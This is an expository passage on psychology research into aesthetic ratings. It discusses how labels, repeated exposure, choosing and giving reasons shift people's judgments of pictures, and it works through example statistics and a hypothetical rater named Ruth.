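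Bellaiche and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred a wine when the researchers falsely told them it was more expensive. They also cite evidence that people prefer an artwork labelled as an original to an identical one labelled as a forgery. A high price tag might similarly raise a picture's beauty rating, but neither result shows by how much.

### Distorting and informing context

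A researcher who finds a label effect still has to decide whether to correct for it, and the average ratings look the same whether the label changed c or u in the measurement equation. The shift is an error if the label changed c, but if it changed u, the new rating correctly reflects a changed preference.

Suppose Ruth rates a photograph of an orange sunset 6, then reads in the caption that the colours come from smog and lowers her rating to 4. Foster (1992), in *Aesthetic Disillusionment*, uses that term for cases like this, in which a fact that isn't visible in the object reduces someone's appreciation of it. If the researcher wants to know how beautiful the colours look, the 6 is the better measure, because the caption influenced the 4. But Ruth may have given the 6 because she thought the sky was clean, in which case the 4 is her opinion of the scene now that she knows what it is.

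A caption informs people only if it is accurate. According to Scientific American's *Fact or Fiction?*, pollution changes the colours of a sunset, but whether it makes them more beautiful depends on the amount of pollution and on personal taste. *The Science of Sunsets*, from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, explains that sunsets are red because sunlight travels much further through the air than at midday. If the caption attributed the orange sky entirely to smog, Ruth's 4 would be based partly on a mistake.

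A researcher could check this by telling Ruth that the smog story was false. If she then returns to 6, her rating depended on a belief about the scene. If she stays at 4 although she no longer believes the story, the caption is still biasing her rating. The test isn't perfect, because she might return to 6 merely to be consistent with her first answer.

Duer and colleagues distinguish feelings about the object from feelings caused by something else. Gloom after reading about an execution has nothing to do with a photograph of a mine, so its effect on the rating is clearly an error. Dismay about the mine itself is relevant to how people value the picture, and Duer and colleagues call the resulting judgements "biased, but functional". The effect is stronger on people who care about nature, which fits this view, though a misleading caption could sway their ratings through the same concern.

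The AI label is harder to classify. Wang and colleagues accept that some people reject AI art because of real ethical objections, such as the loss of artists' work or the use of their pictures without consent. A lower rating from someone with those objections may accurately reflect a preference about how art is made. The labels in these experiments were often false, so the ratings don't show an informed opinion of those particular paintings, but they may still predict how the person would respond to a true label.

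Whether to remove a label's effect depends on what the ratings are for. A researcher comparing the visual appeal of two images should hide who made them or give both the same label. If the aim is to predict which picture Ruth would enjoy having at home, the researcher should give her any true information she would have there and leave its effect in the rating.

### Calculating a label effect and its uncertainty

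The pollution study provides enough figures to calculate the effect of the captions. The difference between the averages is 3.73 − 3.21, or 0.52. The standard deviations between people were 0.98 with the neutral texts and 1.07 with the negative ones. Assuming that the 501 participants split almost evenly, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.98²/250 + 1.07²/251) = 0.092

The 95% confidence interval is 0.52 ± 1.96 × 0.092, or 0.34 to 0.70. The negative captions clearly lowered the average, but the true effect could be as small as a third of a point. The groups also overlapped a lot. With d = 0.50, a random person from the neutral group would give a higher average rating than a random person from the negative group only about 64% of the time.

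The calculation uses the 501 people as its sample size because each person's 25 ratings reflect the same strictness and the same kind of caption. Treating all 12,525 ratings as independent would make the interval much too narrow. The interval applies only to these photographs and texts. If the effect varied between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.3, choosing 25 new ones would add a standard error of 0.3/√25, or 0.06. The total standard error would be √(0.092² + 0.06²), or 0.11, and the interval would widen to about 0.30 to 0.74.

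The same method gives a difference of 0.26 between good and bad mood, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.48. The caption effect exceeds the mood effect by 0.26, with an interval of about −0.02 to 0.54, so the study doesn't firmly establish which is larger, although Duer and colleagues conclude that feelings about the pictures matter more than unrelated moods.

An average effect also doesn't show how a label affects Ruth. In the second study by Bellaiche and colleagues, the human label raised beauty ratings by 0.23 on average compared with the AI label, but the effect varied between people with a standard deviation of about 0.36. If the effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter of people rate paintings higher with the AI label. Each participant saw about 15 paintings with each label, and the residual variance of a single rating was 0.90. The standard error of one person's label effect is therefore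 √(0.90/15 + 0.90/15), or 0.35, larger than the average effect. To reduce the standard error to 0.1, Ruth would have to rate about 180 paintings with each label.

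## When asking again changes the answer

Ruth rates an art print 4 in March and 5 in April. Her taste may be the same, with random error lowering the 4 or raising the 5. She may like the print more because she has seen it before. Or answering may have changed her mind, perhaps because she had to think about the print, or because the researcher then asked her to choose between two prints and she picked this one.

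Estimates of noise from repeated ratings assume that the latent preference stayed the same. But seeing a print or answering a question about it can change that preference, so if someone rates the print 4 and later 5, both ratings may be accurate. People who remember their earlier rating may also repeat it, which can hide both noise and real changes in preference.

Random error mostly averages out over many pictures, but it produces a consistent shift if the researcher selects pictures by their first ratings. Suppose Ruth's ratings average 4 and have a reliability of 0.74. The pictures she rated 7 will include many that she rated too high by chance. If she rates them again, their average will be about 4 + 0.74 × 3, or 6.2. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it is easy to mistake for a change of taste.

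### The mere exposure effect

People often come to like something more just because they have encountered it repeatedly. The psychologist Robert Zajonc named this the mere exposure effect in 1968, after finding it with nonsense words, Chinese characters and faces. In the usual experiment, people watch a slideshow in which some items appear more often than others. They give their opinions only at the end, so any difference in liking comes from seeing the items rather than from answering questions about them.

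Smith's 2025 Duke University dissertation, *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, cites a 2017 meta-analysis of 81 articles in which the effect of exposure on liking ranges from d = 0.22 for Chinese characters to d = 0.41 for polygons. (Elsewhere the dissertation gives nearly the same range as correlations, which would make the effects about twice as large.) Liking for visual items follows an inverted U, rising over the early exposures and falling after many more, probably because people get bored.

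The effect also depends on how often the other items appear. In *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, Mrkva and Van Boven (2020) compared earlier experiments in which people saw a Chinese character nine times and rated it from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.77 when other characters in the slideshow appeared three times, but −0.02 when others appeared 243 times. Because these experiments used different people, Mrkva and Van Boven ran one that varied absolute and relative exposure separately. People liked an item more if they had seen it more often than the other items, but the absolute number of exposures had no significant effect.

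In an ordinary retest, Ruth sees every picture equally often, so none gains an advantage. If Mrkva and Van Boven are right, exposure should change her ratings less there than in a slideshow experiment. Exposure could be a problem in a study that mixes old pictures with new ones. Mrkva and Van Boven also found that frequent exposure made ratings more extreme, the opposite of what regression to the mean does. If the pictures Ruth first rated 7 average 6.2 the next time, the two effects may have partly cancelled out.

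### Repeated viewing of art

Mere exposure increases liking less reliably for art. *When Challenging Art Gets Liked* (Belke, Leder and Carbon, 2015) cites an earlier review that found the evidence for paintings and drawings inconclusive. Smith's experiments are consistent with this. In one, 87 people saw 32 of 64 abstract paintings three times, for three seconds each time, and then rated all 64. Average liking was about 2.85 out of 5 for both the repeated and the new paintings.

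Smith then selected the 20 paintings whose liking ratings had risen most with repetition and showed them to new people. Repetition again did not increase liking (2.98 for new paintings and 2.97 for repeated ones). The earlier gains were probably noise, since picking the 20 largest of 64 changes favours paintings whose ratings rose by chance.

Another group in that experiment rated how much the paintings moved them, meaning how powerful or compelling they found each one. Three repetitions lowered their average rating from 3.19 to 2.96, a small but statistically clear drop. Being moved may depend partly on surprise, which wears off. The effect of repetition depended on what people were asked to rate, so a researcher can't assume that a result for liking also holds for beauty or emotional impact.

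Smith also tested Chinese characters, for which older studies had found an effect. Thirty-six students who couldn't read the characters gave an average beauty rating of 3.44 to those they had seen five times and 3.38 to new ones. The difference was not significant, but an experiment with so few people could easily have missed a small effect.

Some results for art do show an effect of earlier exposure. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* reports that people gave slightly higher liking ratings to works from an earlier session than to new ones (3.4 against 3.2). But in separate tests, the difference was clear only for portraits, and only among people who had received training. Faces don't always show the effect either. *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often* (Young, 2022) reports that a team led by Jason Chow at Vanderbilt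 University failed to replicate it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, showed 40 people the same photographs of buildings twice and asked both times whether each one was beautiful. The proportion of "beautiful" answers didn't change significantly, although electrical recordings showed that the brain responded differently to ordinary photographs the second time. People judged every photograph both times, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having seen a photograph before from the effect of having judged it. Individual answers could also have changed in opposite directions, leaving the overall proportion about the same.

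### Looking compared with judging

Belke and colleagues separated the effect of rating portraits from the effect of seeing them repeatedly. They used conventional portraits by painters such as Leonardo and Manet, and challenging ones by painters such as Picasso and Klee. Forty-eight people rated how much they liked ten of these portraits. Half of them then rated each portrait on 20 other scales, such as how warm or how ambiguous it was. The other half looked at each portrait 20 times, for the same average time, without answering any questions. Everyone then rated their liking again.

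In a second experiment, other people viewed the portraits 20 times, for only half a second each time. The table shows average liking, on a seven-point scale, among the half of each group who knew less about art.

| Between the two liking ratings | Challenging portraits, before | After | Conventional portraits, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated each portrait on 20 scales | 2.72 | 3.78 | 4.30 | 4.42 |
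| Looked 20 times, 2.9 seconds each | 3.00 | 2.90 | 4.02 | 4.22 |
| Looked 20 times, half a second each | 3.06 | 3.27 | 4.04 | 4.30 |

Rating the challenging portraits raised liking by about a point, but only looking at them for the same time did not raise it. With new portraits and new people, rating also raised liking among those who knew less about art, from 2.48 to 3.25. Belke and colleagues think the questions made people work out what a difficult picture was about, and that people enjoyed succeeding.

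Each row of the table represents only 11 or 12 people, and the result didn't hold for those who knew more about art. For them, liking of the challenging portraits rose by 0.35 after rating and 0.40 after looking. Across all 48 people in the first experiment, the gains were about 0.7 after rating and 0.15 after looking. A researcher who asks many questions about each picture should therefore expect some of the questions to change how much people like it. Asking only for a second beauty rating probably has a smaller effect, since it gives people less to think about.

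### The free-choice experiment

Choosing between two things is another way of answering, and psychologists have studied its effects for much longer. In 1956 Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice experiment, in which people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. On average, the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's falls. The sum of the rise and the fall is called the spread.

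For half a century, most psychologists took the spread as evidence that choosing changes preferences. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable about the good points of what they rejected and the bad points of what they chose, and ease the discomfort by revising their opinions. In Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, the same result occurs without discomfort, because people infer what they like partly from what they choose.

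Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that a spread would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose Ruth's preferences for two prints, in rating points, are 5.5 and 4.5, but random errors of half a point lead her to rate both 5. She then chooses the print she prefers. When she rates the prints again, the old errors don't recur, so her new ratings are, on average, 5.5 and 4.5.

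| | True value | First rating | Average later rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print she chose | 5.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Print she rejected | 4.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Gap | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The researcher only learned from her choice which print she had preferred all along. Choosing it did not make her like it more, though the new one-point gap makes it look that way.

Ruth won't always choose the better print. If her preferences are stable and the random errors in her choice and her later ratings are unrelated, the average spread for a pair is

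average spread = (2q − 1) × (true gap − gap in the first ratings)

Here q is the probability that she chooses the first print, and each gap is the first print's value minus the second's. The Bradley-Terry formula gives q = 0.73 for a true gap of one unit. If one unit equals one rating point, the average spread is 0.46 × (1 − 0) = 0.46.

Ordinary noise can make the artefact large. Suppose ratings have a reliability of 0.74 and an error variance of 0.5, and that tastes and errors follow bell curves. Two pictures with the same rating then differ in true value by about 0.7 of a point on average. Someone who always chose the better picture would show an average spread of 0.7 even if their tastes stayed the same.

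Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-induced preference change in the free-choice paradigm*, confirmed the argument by simulating people with fixed preferences. Difficult choices produced a clear spread and easy choices almost none. An easy choice adds little information because the first ratings already show which item the person prefers. Psychologists had often used this contrast as evidence for dissonance, but both explanations predict it, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

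The same problem affects experiments that use only choices. Chen and Risen discuss a study by Egan, Santos and Bloom, who offered four-year-olds stickers that the children had rated equally. A child who chose sticker A over B then chose between B and a third sticker, C. Only 37% picked B, which the researchers took as a sign that rejecting B had made it less attractive. But if the child already preferred A to B, three orders of preference are possible: ABC, ACB and CAB. B ranks above C only in the first, so a child with fixed tastes would pick B about a third of the time.

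### Choosing after both ratings

To measure the artefact in real people, Chen and Risen needed a control group whose choices were known but couldn't have affected the ratings, so they had this group choose at the end.

In the first experiment, 80 people ranked 15 postcard-sized art prints. Half of them then chose between the prints they had ranked 7th and 9th, and ranked all 15 again. The other half ranked the prints twice before making that choice. Because this group chose last, any movement in their rankings towards the print they later chose must reflect what they already preferred. The second experiment, with 100 people, used a single choice and promised participants the print they chose, to make dissonance more likely to appear. The table gives the average spread in ranking places, with intervals calculated from the published standard deviations.

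| | Chose between rankings | Chose after both rankings | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 2.20 | 1.75 | 0.45 (−0.87 to 1.77) |
| Experiment 2 | 1.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 (−0.04 to 2.04) |

In both experiments, the ratings of people who hadn't yet chosen spread clearly in favour of the print they would later choose. With the method used in older studies, the whole 2.20 or 1.94 would have counted as an effect of choosing, although much of it was an artefact.

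Including a control group that ranked twice without choosing didn't solve the problem in many older studies. Researchers usually dropped people who had chosen the lower-ranked item, but they couldn't drop the equivalent people from the control group because they didn't know what anyone in that group would have chosen. Chen and Risen applied this method to their first experiment and got a spurious but statistically significant effect (p = 0.046).

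Choosing may still have an effect. The intervals in Chen and Risen's results include differences of more than 1.5 places, and the difference in the second experiment is equivalent to d = 0.38. The control group may also make the artefact look larger than it is. If people's tastes drift during the session, a choice made just after the second ranking will agree with it unusually well. Chen and Risen found little sign of this. In the first experiment, the choice contradicted the second ranking for 10% of the control group and 13% of the other participants.

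### Replies to the criticism

Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that stable preferences always produce a positive spread. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), showed that this is false by constructing a model that satisfies all of Chen and Risen's assumptions but can produce a negative spread.

The proof assumes that if someone rates one item two points above another, the gap will average two points the next time. Regression to the mean makes this wrong. Suppose Ruth rates two prints 7 and 5, but the true gap is 0.8. She chooses the better print 69% of the time, and the formula gives an average spread of 0.38 × (0.8 − 2), or −0.46. When the first ratings are equal, as in the earlier example, the spread can't be negative if she chooses the better print more than half the time. Alós-Ferrer and Shi prove that the original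 claim holds in this case.

They agree that the design is flawed, but argue that decades of positive results remain informative because the flaw doesn't always bias results in the same direction. This argument is only partly convincing, because their model shows that a negative artefact is possible but not that it is common, and researchers usually chose pairs with equal or nearly equal ratings. Chen and Risen's control groups, in which people rated actual prints, also showed a positive spread.

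Later experiments that avoid the artefact provide better evidence. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 such studies with 2,191 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.40 (95% interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no evidence of publication bias. Judging by the spread of results in Chen and Risen's second experiment, an effect of this size would move two prints about one place further apart in a ranking of 15. An experiment with 50 people in each group has only about an even chance of detecting this effect, so Chen and Risen's results are compatible with the meta-analysis.

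Ratings may start to change before a person has finished choosing. In *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice* (Lee and Holyoak, 2023), some participants rated two snacks side by side while deciding between them. Their ratings of the two snacks had already moved apart before they reported a choice. When they later rated the snacks separately, the gap had shrunk but was still larger than at the start.

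Lee and Holyoak describe a model in which people start with imprecise estimates of how much they like things and refine them when a choice is difficult. If Ruth did this, her rating after the choice may be more accurate. But if she is defending a decision she can't undo, the later rating contains a new systematic error. The spread is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to decide which rating to trust.

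### Random assignment of the choice

The artefact disappears if chance decides which item a person believes they chose. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which Tali Sharot's team asked people to choose between holiday destinations that supposedly flashed up too fast to see. Only nonsense symbols had appeared, so the choices couldn't reveal any preference. People still rated the destination they believed they had chosen more highly afterwards. Critics object that picking between options people can't see hardly counts as a choice.

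Johansson and colleagues secretly reversed some of people's real choices. Forty participants saw 15 pairs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. For six pairs, the experimenter then handed them a card and asked why they had chosen that face. In three of these, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the face they had rejected. After explaining their choice, participants rated both faces in the pair. They later chose again from all the pairs without any tricks, and finally rated every face on its own. Participants noticed only about a third of the swaps, even counting those who mentioned something odd only at the end. This failure is called choice blindness.

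People chose the same face again 93.3% of the time when there had been no swap, but returned to their original choice only 56.6% of the time after a swap. In the final ratings, they scored the face they had originally chosen 1.2 points higher than the other on a ten-point scale when there had been no swap, and 0.2 points higher after one. Most of this change came from higher ratings for the face they had originally rejected.

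When people failed to notice a swap, they returned to their original choice only 43.8% of the time. This figure is a less reliable measure of the effect, because people may have missed swaps more often when they had no strong preference. The 56.6% figure includes every swap, so comparing it with 93.3% avoids this problem.

People also spent longer looking at the rejected face after a swap, so mere exposure might explain the change. A second experiment tested this with two new groups of 20. One group repeated the swaps without the ratings, and people chose the same face again 83.3% of the time without a swap and 61.6% with one. In the other group, the experimenter openly handed people either the chosen or the rejected face to look at for ten seconds. They later repeated their choice 88.3% of the time after looking at the chosen face and 78.3% after looking at the rejected one.

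Johansson and colleagues conclude that exposure can't be the mechanism. It probably isn't the whole explanation, but their experiment was too small to rule out that it contributes. The swap lowered consistency by 22 percentage points, and the extra viewing lowered it by 10. Even if every trial counts as independent, the 12-point difference has a 95% interval of about −9 to 32.

The results show that a false belief about a past choice can change later answers, but not how far it changed what people felt. Someone who has just explained aloud why a face is attractive may choose it again to be consistent. The final ratings, in which people rated each face on its own, make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

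### A design that separates the causes

Suppose a researcher has 60 prints and wants to know why ratings change over a week. The researcher randomly divides the prints into three sets of 20 for each person and counterbalances the sets across the group. The averages in the last column are invented.

| Set | First week | Second week | Average rating in the second week |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Not shown | Rate | 4.0 |
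| Viewed | Look without answering | Rate | 4.1 |
| Rated | Look for the same time and rate | Rate | 4.3 |

Seeing the prints raised the ratings by 0.1, the difference between the viewed and new sets. Answering raised them by another 0.2, the difference between the rated and viewed sets. If the effects are the same for everyone, and private taste and noise are as large as Hönekopp found for faces, each difference would have a margin of error of about 0.06 with 100 people. For Ruth alone the margin would be about 0.6, so we can't tell from her ratings whether answering affected her.

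These averages also miss changes that differ from print to print. If seeing the prints again makes Ruth like some more and others less, the average stays the same and the changes look like noise. Rating the same set a third time, another week later, helps to separate lasting changes from random error. Random error adds the same amount to the variance of the difference between any two ratings, while lasting changes build up over time. Suppose the differences have a variance of 1.2 from one week to the next and 1.4 from the first week to the third. The extra 0.2 is the variance of the lasting change in one week. That leaves 1.0 for the random errors in two ratings, or 0.5 for each. A change that has gone by the next week, such as a passing mood, still counts as noise.

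To measure the effect of choosing, the researcher needs additional prints, paired so that each person gave both prints in a pair the same first rating. People choose one print from each pair, making half of these choices, picked at random, before the second rating and the rest after it. The spread for the later choices estimates the artefact, and any extra spread for the earlier choices estimates the effect of choosing.

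If relative exposure matters as much as Mrkva and Van Boven found, mixing new and familiar prints may exaggerate the effect of seeing a print beforehand, because the familiar prints stand out against the new ones as they wouldn't in an ordinary retest. The researcher can avoid this by giving each treatment to a different group and having everyone rate all 60 prints in the second week. But people differ in how strictly they rate, which then adds to the uncertainty, so the same precision would take more than 500 people in each group instead of 100 in total.

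## Whether people have a settled taste and can report it

Suppose Ruth rates the harbour photograph 5 and says that she likes the light on the water. She may be wrong about the reason, because a flattering caption might have impressed her more than the light did. But to rate the photograph accurately, she only has to know how much she likes it, not why. Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that people know even how much they like something, and others doubt that people have a settled taste to report.

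### Explaining a preference

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports the classic evidence that people misjudge their own reasons. In what was presented as a consumer survey in a shop, 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it.

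In another of their experiments, students watched one of two interviews with the same teacher, who behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. Most of those who saw the warm version rated his looks, mannerisms and accent as attractive, while most of those who saw the cold version rated them as irritating. Both groups denied that their opinion of the man had influenced these ratings. Students who saw the cold version believed instead that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him.

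Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their reactions with general theories about what usually causes such reactions. They tested this with a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Some of the 152 readers read the full scene, and others read it without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description changed the scene's emotional impact by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale, but 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact. Readers who hadn't seen it predicted much the same effect. Reading the description apparently gave people no better idea of its influence than guessing would have.

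The stockings study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Each shopper saw only one arrangement, so she couldn't observe the effect of position, which appears only when a researcher compares many choices. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. A philosophical article, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics about introspection have misread the case because they misunderstand what introspection is supposed to tell us. A shopper could know which pair seemed best to her without knowing why.

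Asking Ruth whether a caption influenced her rating is therefore a poor way to find out, and randomly assigning captions is much better.

### How giving reasons changes liking

If people partly guess at why they like something, asking them for reasons may change how much they like it, because they may adjust their opinion to fit the guess. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested this on 49 students who tasted five strawberry jams. Half of them wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while the others wrote about an unrelated decision. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the correlation with trained tasters' rankings was 0.55 for students who gave no reasons and 0.11 for those who did. In Wilson and Schooler's second study, 243 students chose university courses, and those who analysed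 their reasons also agreed less with expert opinion.

The students could disagree with the experts and still report their own taste accurately. The MIT Press Reader adds that most of them tasted all five jams before writing any reasons, so they may have struggled to remember the flavours. In an early version of the experiment, five students wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to settle the matter.

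In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) avoided the need for experts by asking people later whether they were happy with their choice. Forty-three women looked at five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous pictures, two of which were captioned photographs of cats. About half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest answered questions about their studies and career plans. All of them then rated the posters and chose one to take home, without the experimenter watching. About three weeks later, a different experimenter phoned to ask whether they had hung the poster up and how much they liked it.

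| | No reasons | Gave reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average liking of the art posters (1–9) | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Average liking of the humorous posters (1–9) | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Chose an art poster | 20 of 21 (95%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| Later satisfaction (standard scores) | 0.26 | −0.26 |

Wilson and colleagues think that people find it hard to put the appeal of the Monet into words but easy to say something nice about a cat on a rope. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, and the opinions their reasons implied correlated at 0.93 with their ratings. The researchers think the women later forgot these reasons, returned to their usual way of judging pictures and regretted their choice.

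The results only partly fit that account. Women who gave reasons but still chose an art poster should have had little to regret, yet their later satisfaction averaged −0.10, compared with 0.23 for women who chose an art poster without giving reasons. Most of the drop in satisfaction therefore occurred among women who chose the same kind of poster as the control group. These groups had only 14 and 19 members, who selected themselves by choosing art posters, so the comparison can't refute the theory. The main results are also imprecise. The 32-percentage-point difference in choosing art has a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 54 points. Neither the jam study nor the poster study seems to have had a large direct replication.

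The effect on ratings was concentrated among women who had taken few art courses. Giving reasons lowered their average rating of the art posters from 7.4 to 5.6, but hardly changed the others' average (6.3 and 6.5). This is consistent with Belke and colleagues' portrait experiment, in which answering many questions raised liking mainly among people who knew less about art. People who know little about a subject may have less settled opinions about it, or may just find their opinions harder to explain.

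Giving reasons could also make ratings noisier. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, asked 32 students to rate the attractiveness of Chinese characters twice, about 50 minutes apart. Half had to think hard and find clear reasons before each rating, and half had to follow their first impression. The two ratings differed by an average of 7.85 points in the first group and 5.83 in the second, on a 50-unit scale. If the changes follow a bell curve, these figures imply noise with a standard deviation of about 0.84 for a deliberate rating and 0.62 for a quick one, converted to a scale from 1 to 7.

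In a similar experiment, 73 students rated paintings from the Museum of Modern Art in New York and the Museum of Bad Art in Boston. Deliberation again made ratings slightly less consistent, and it didn't help students tell the two collections apart. With jellybeans, people who received no special instructions were about as consistent as those who followed their first impression, so deliberating probably reduced consistency, rather than first impressions increasing it.

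This evidence is suggestive but weak, because the samples were small and the results for both the characters and the paintings were of borderline statistical significance. A related claim is that people make better decisions after a distraction than after deliberation. *On making the right choice*, which combined a meta-analysis with a large replication, found no reliable support for it.

Collecting all the ratings before asking for reasons is still sensible, since it has no downside. The researcher doesn't need to discourage Ruth from paying attention to her feelings. Wilson and colleagues cite evidence that people can focus on a feeling without disrupting it, as long as they don't try to explain it.

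### Failing to notice a swapped choice

People can know what they like and still give the wrong reasons for it. Choice blindness seems to raise a more serious doubt, that they may not know which of two things they preferred. In the original experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick, which the team reused in its study of preference change, to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice.

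Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers included those mentioned only afterwards. People defended the swapped faces with as much confidence, detail and emotion as they showed for their real choices. Some praised features that only the swapped face had. Others described the face they had originally chosen, saying, for example, that they had picked a woman for her smile while holding a picture of a solemn one. So at least some of them still had a trace of their original preference.

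The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) swapped jams and teas that people had just tasted or smelled, and people failed to notice many of the swaps.

Johansson and colleagues tested whether people missed swaps because they confused similar faces. They used two sets of pairs, which other people had rated 5.7 and 3.4 for similarity on a ten-point scale, and participants missed about as many swaps in both sets. But two faces can look different and still be equally attractive, which gives people little reason to care which one they get. This probably wasn't true of most pairs, at least in the team's later experiment, where people chose the same face again 93% of the time if there had been no swap.

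Politeness is harder to rule out as a reason people don't report swaps. According to The Psychologist, Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews after the experiment confirmed that people had really missed the swaps and weren't just afraid to mention them. But Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues found in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* that whether people report swaps depends on what they think of the experimenter. Their 77 students did the task on a computer, with a button for "I chose the other card". For two of the three groups, a fake error message appeared partway through, and an actor posing as a researcher fixed it either confidently or ineptly. Of those who had met the inept researcher, 44% reported the next swap, compared with 11% of those who had met the confident one and 13% of those who had seen no error.

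The difference was no longer clear by the last swap, and a similar experiment with 442 people online found only a small effect at the start. Marchant and colleagues suggest that people sense something is wrong but report it only if the signal is strong enough, and that a weaker signal is enough when they think mistakes are likely. They also cite an experiment by Petitmengin and others in which 80% of people detected the swap after an interviewer helped them recall how they had chosen, compared with 33% without such help.

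*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) looked for signs that people notice swaps they don't report. In two experiments with 64 participants in total, pupils widened more after a swap, whether or not the person mentioned it. The paper presents this as conclusive evidence that people noticed but kept quiet, but it isn't conclusive, because pupils can respond to something unexpected that a person hasn't consciously registered. People may also have looked less at the picture they rejected, so it may have seemed newer when it reappeared. In the larger experiment, participants guessed which photograph had scored higher in a contest, so their answers didn't have to reflect their own taste.

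People report a swap only if they remember the chosen face, consider a mistake possible and are willing to say so. They may also rely on their memory of what they did. In Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), *The right face at the wrong place*, people confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted when they reached them by the wrong action. Choice blindness is therefore weak evidence against Ruth's rating of a picture in front of her, but better evidence that she can't confirm a past choice by explaining it. Accepting a swap can also change her later ratings (Johansson et al., 2013). Strong preferences are presumably less susceptible to these effects. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2012), in *Preference Change through Choice*, point out that no psychological trick would make someone prefer a death sentence.

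### Doubts about aesthetic satisfaction

Some philosophers extend these doubts to the feeling itself. In *A New Problem for Aesthetics* (2011), Kevin Melchionne argues that people often find it hard to grasp their own aesthetic experience, so their sense of their own taste is unreliable. He rejects the saying that someone may know nothing about art but knows what they like. Eric Schwitzgebel argues more generally in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008) that people often misjudge even their current conscious experience, including their emotions.

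The traditional reply is that a person can't be wrong about a present feeling, because there is no difference between enjoying something and seeming to enjoy it. This is more plausible for a momentary pleasure than for lasting satisfaction. If Ruth says she loves a print but never looks at it and gives it away within a month, we have good reason to doubt her. If she says only that she felt some pleasure just now, it is hard to imagine what evidence would show she was mistaken. Her choices, key presses and pupil size all depend on more than pleasure, and researchers decided what those measures mean partly by comparing them with what people said.

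The wording of the question therefore also matters here. "How much beauty do you feel from this image?" is about the present moment, so there is little room for error. To answer "How much do you like this kind of picture?", Ruth has to remember past experiences, select typical ones and summarise them, and she can make a mistake at each step.

### Five accounts of what lies behind an answer

Even if Ruth reports her feelings accurately, they may not reflect a settled taste. The measurement equation assumes that she has a latent preference before anyone asks, and that her answers vary around it because of context and random error. Other accounts differ on how much of that preference exists before someone asks.

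The economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people have consistent preferences but have to discover them. They respond impulsively to an unfamiliar task, and with practice and feedback their choices come closer to what they want. Living with a poster for three weeks might provide that kind of experience. But repeated viewing can also change how much someone likes a picture, so if Ruth's ratings become steadier, she may have discovered a taste she already had or formed a new one.

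Paul Slovic, who discovered preference reversals with Sarah Lichtenstein, drew a more radical conclusion in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). As Ghafouri and colleagues summarise it, people build preferences when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant, rather than consulting a complete order they already have. A constructed preference needn't be arbitrary. If Ruth would choose the harbour over the forest in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues would count that as a real but weak preference.

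In *"Coherent Arbitrariness"* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked business students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered about $16. Yet almost all the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one. The arbitrary number changed how much they would pay but had little effect on which of two similar products they valued more. Later experiments by other economists have often found weaker effects, so the original effect was probably unusually large.

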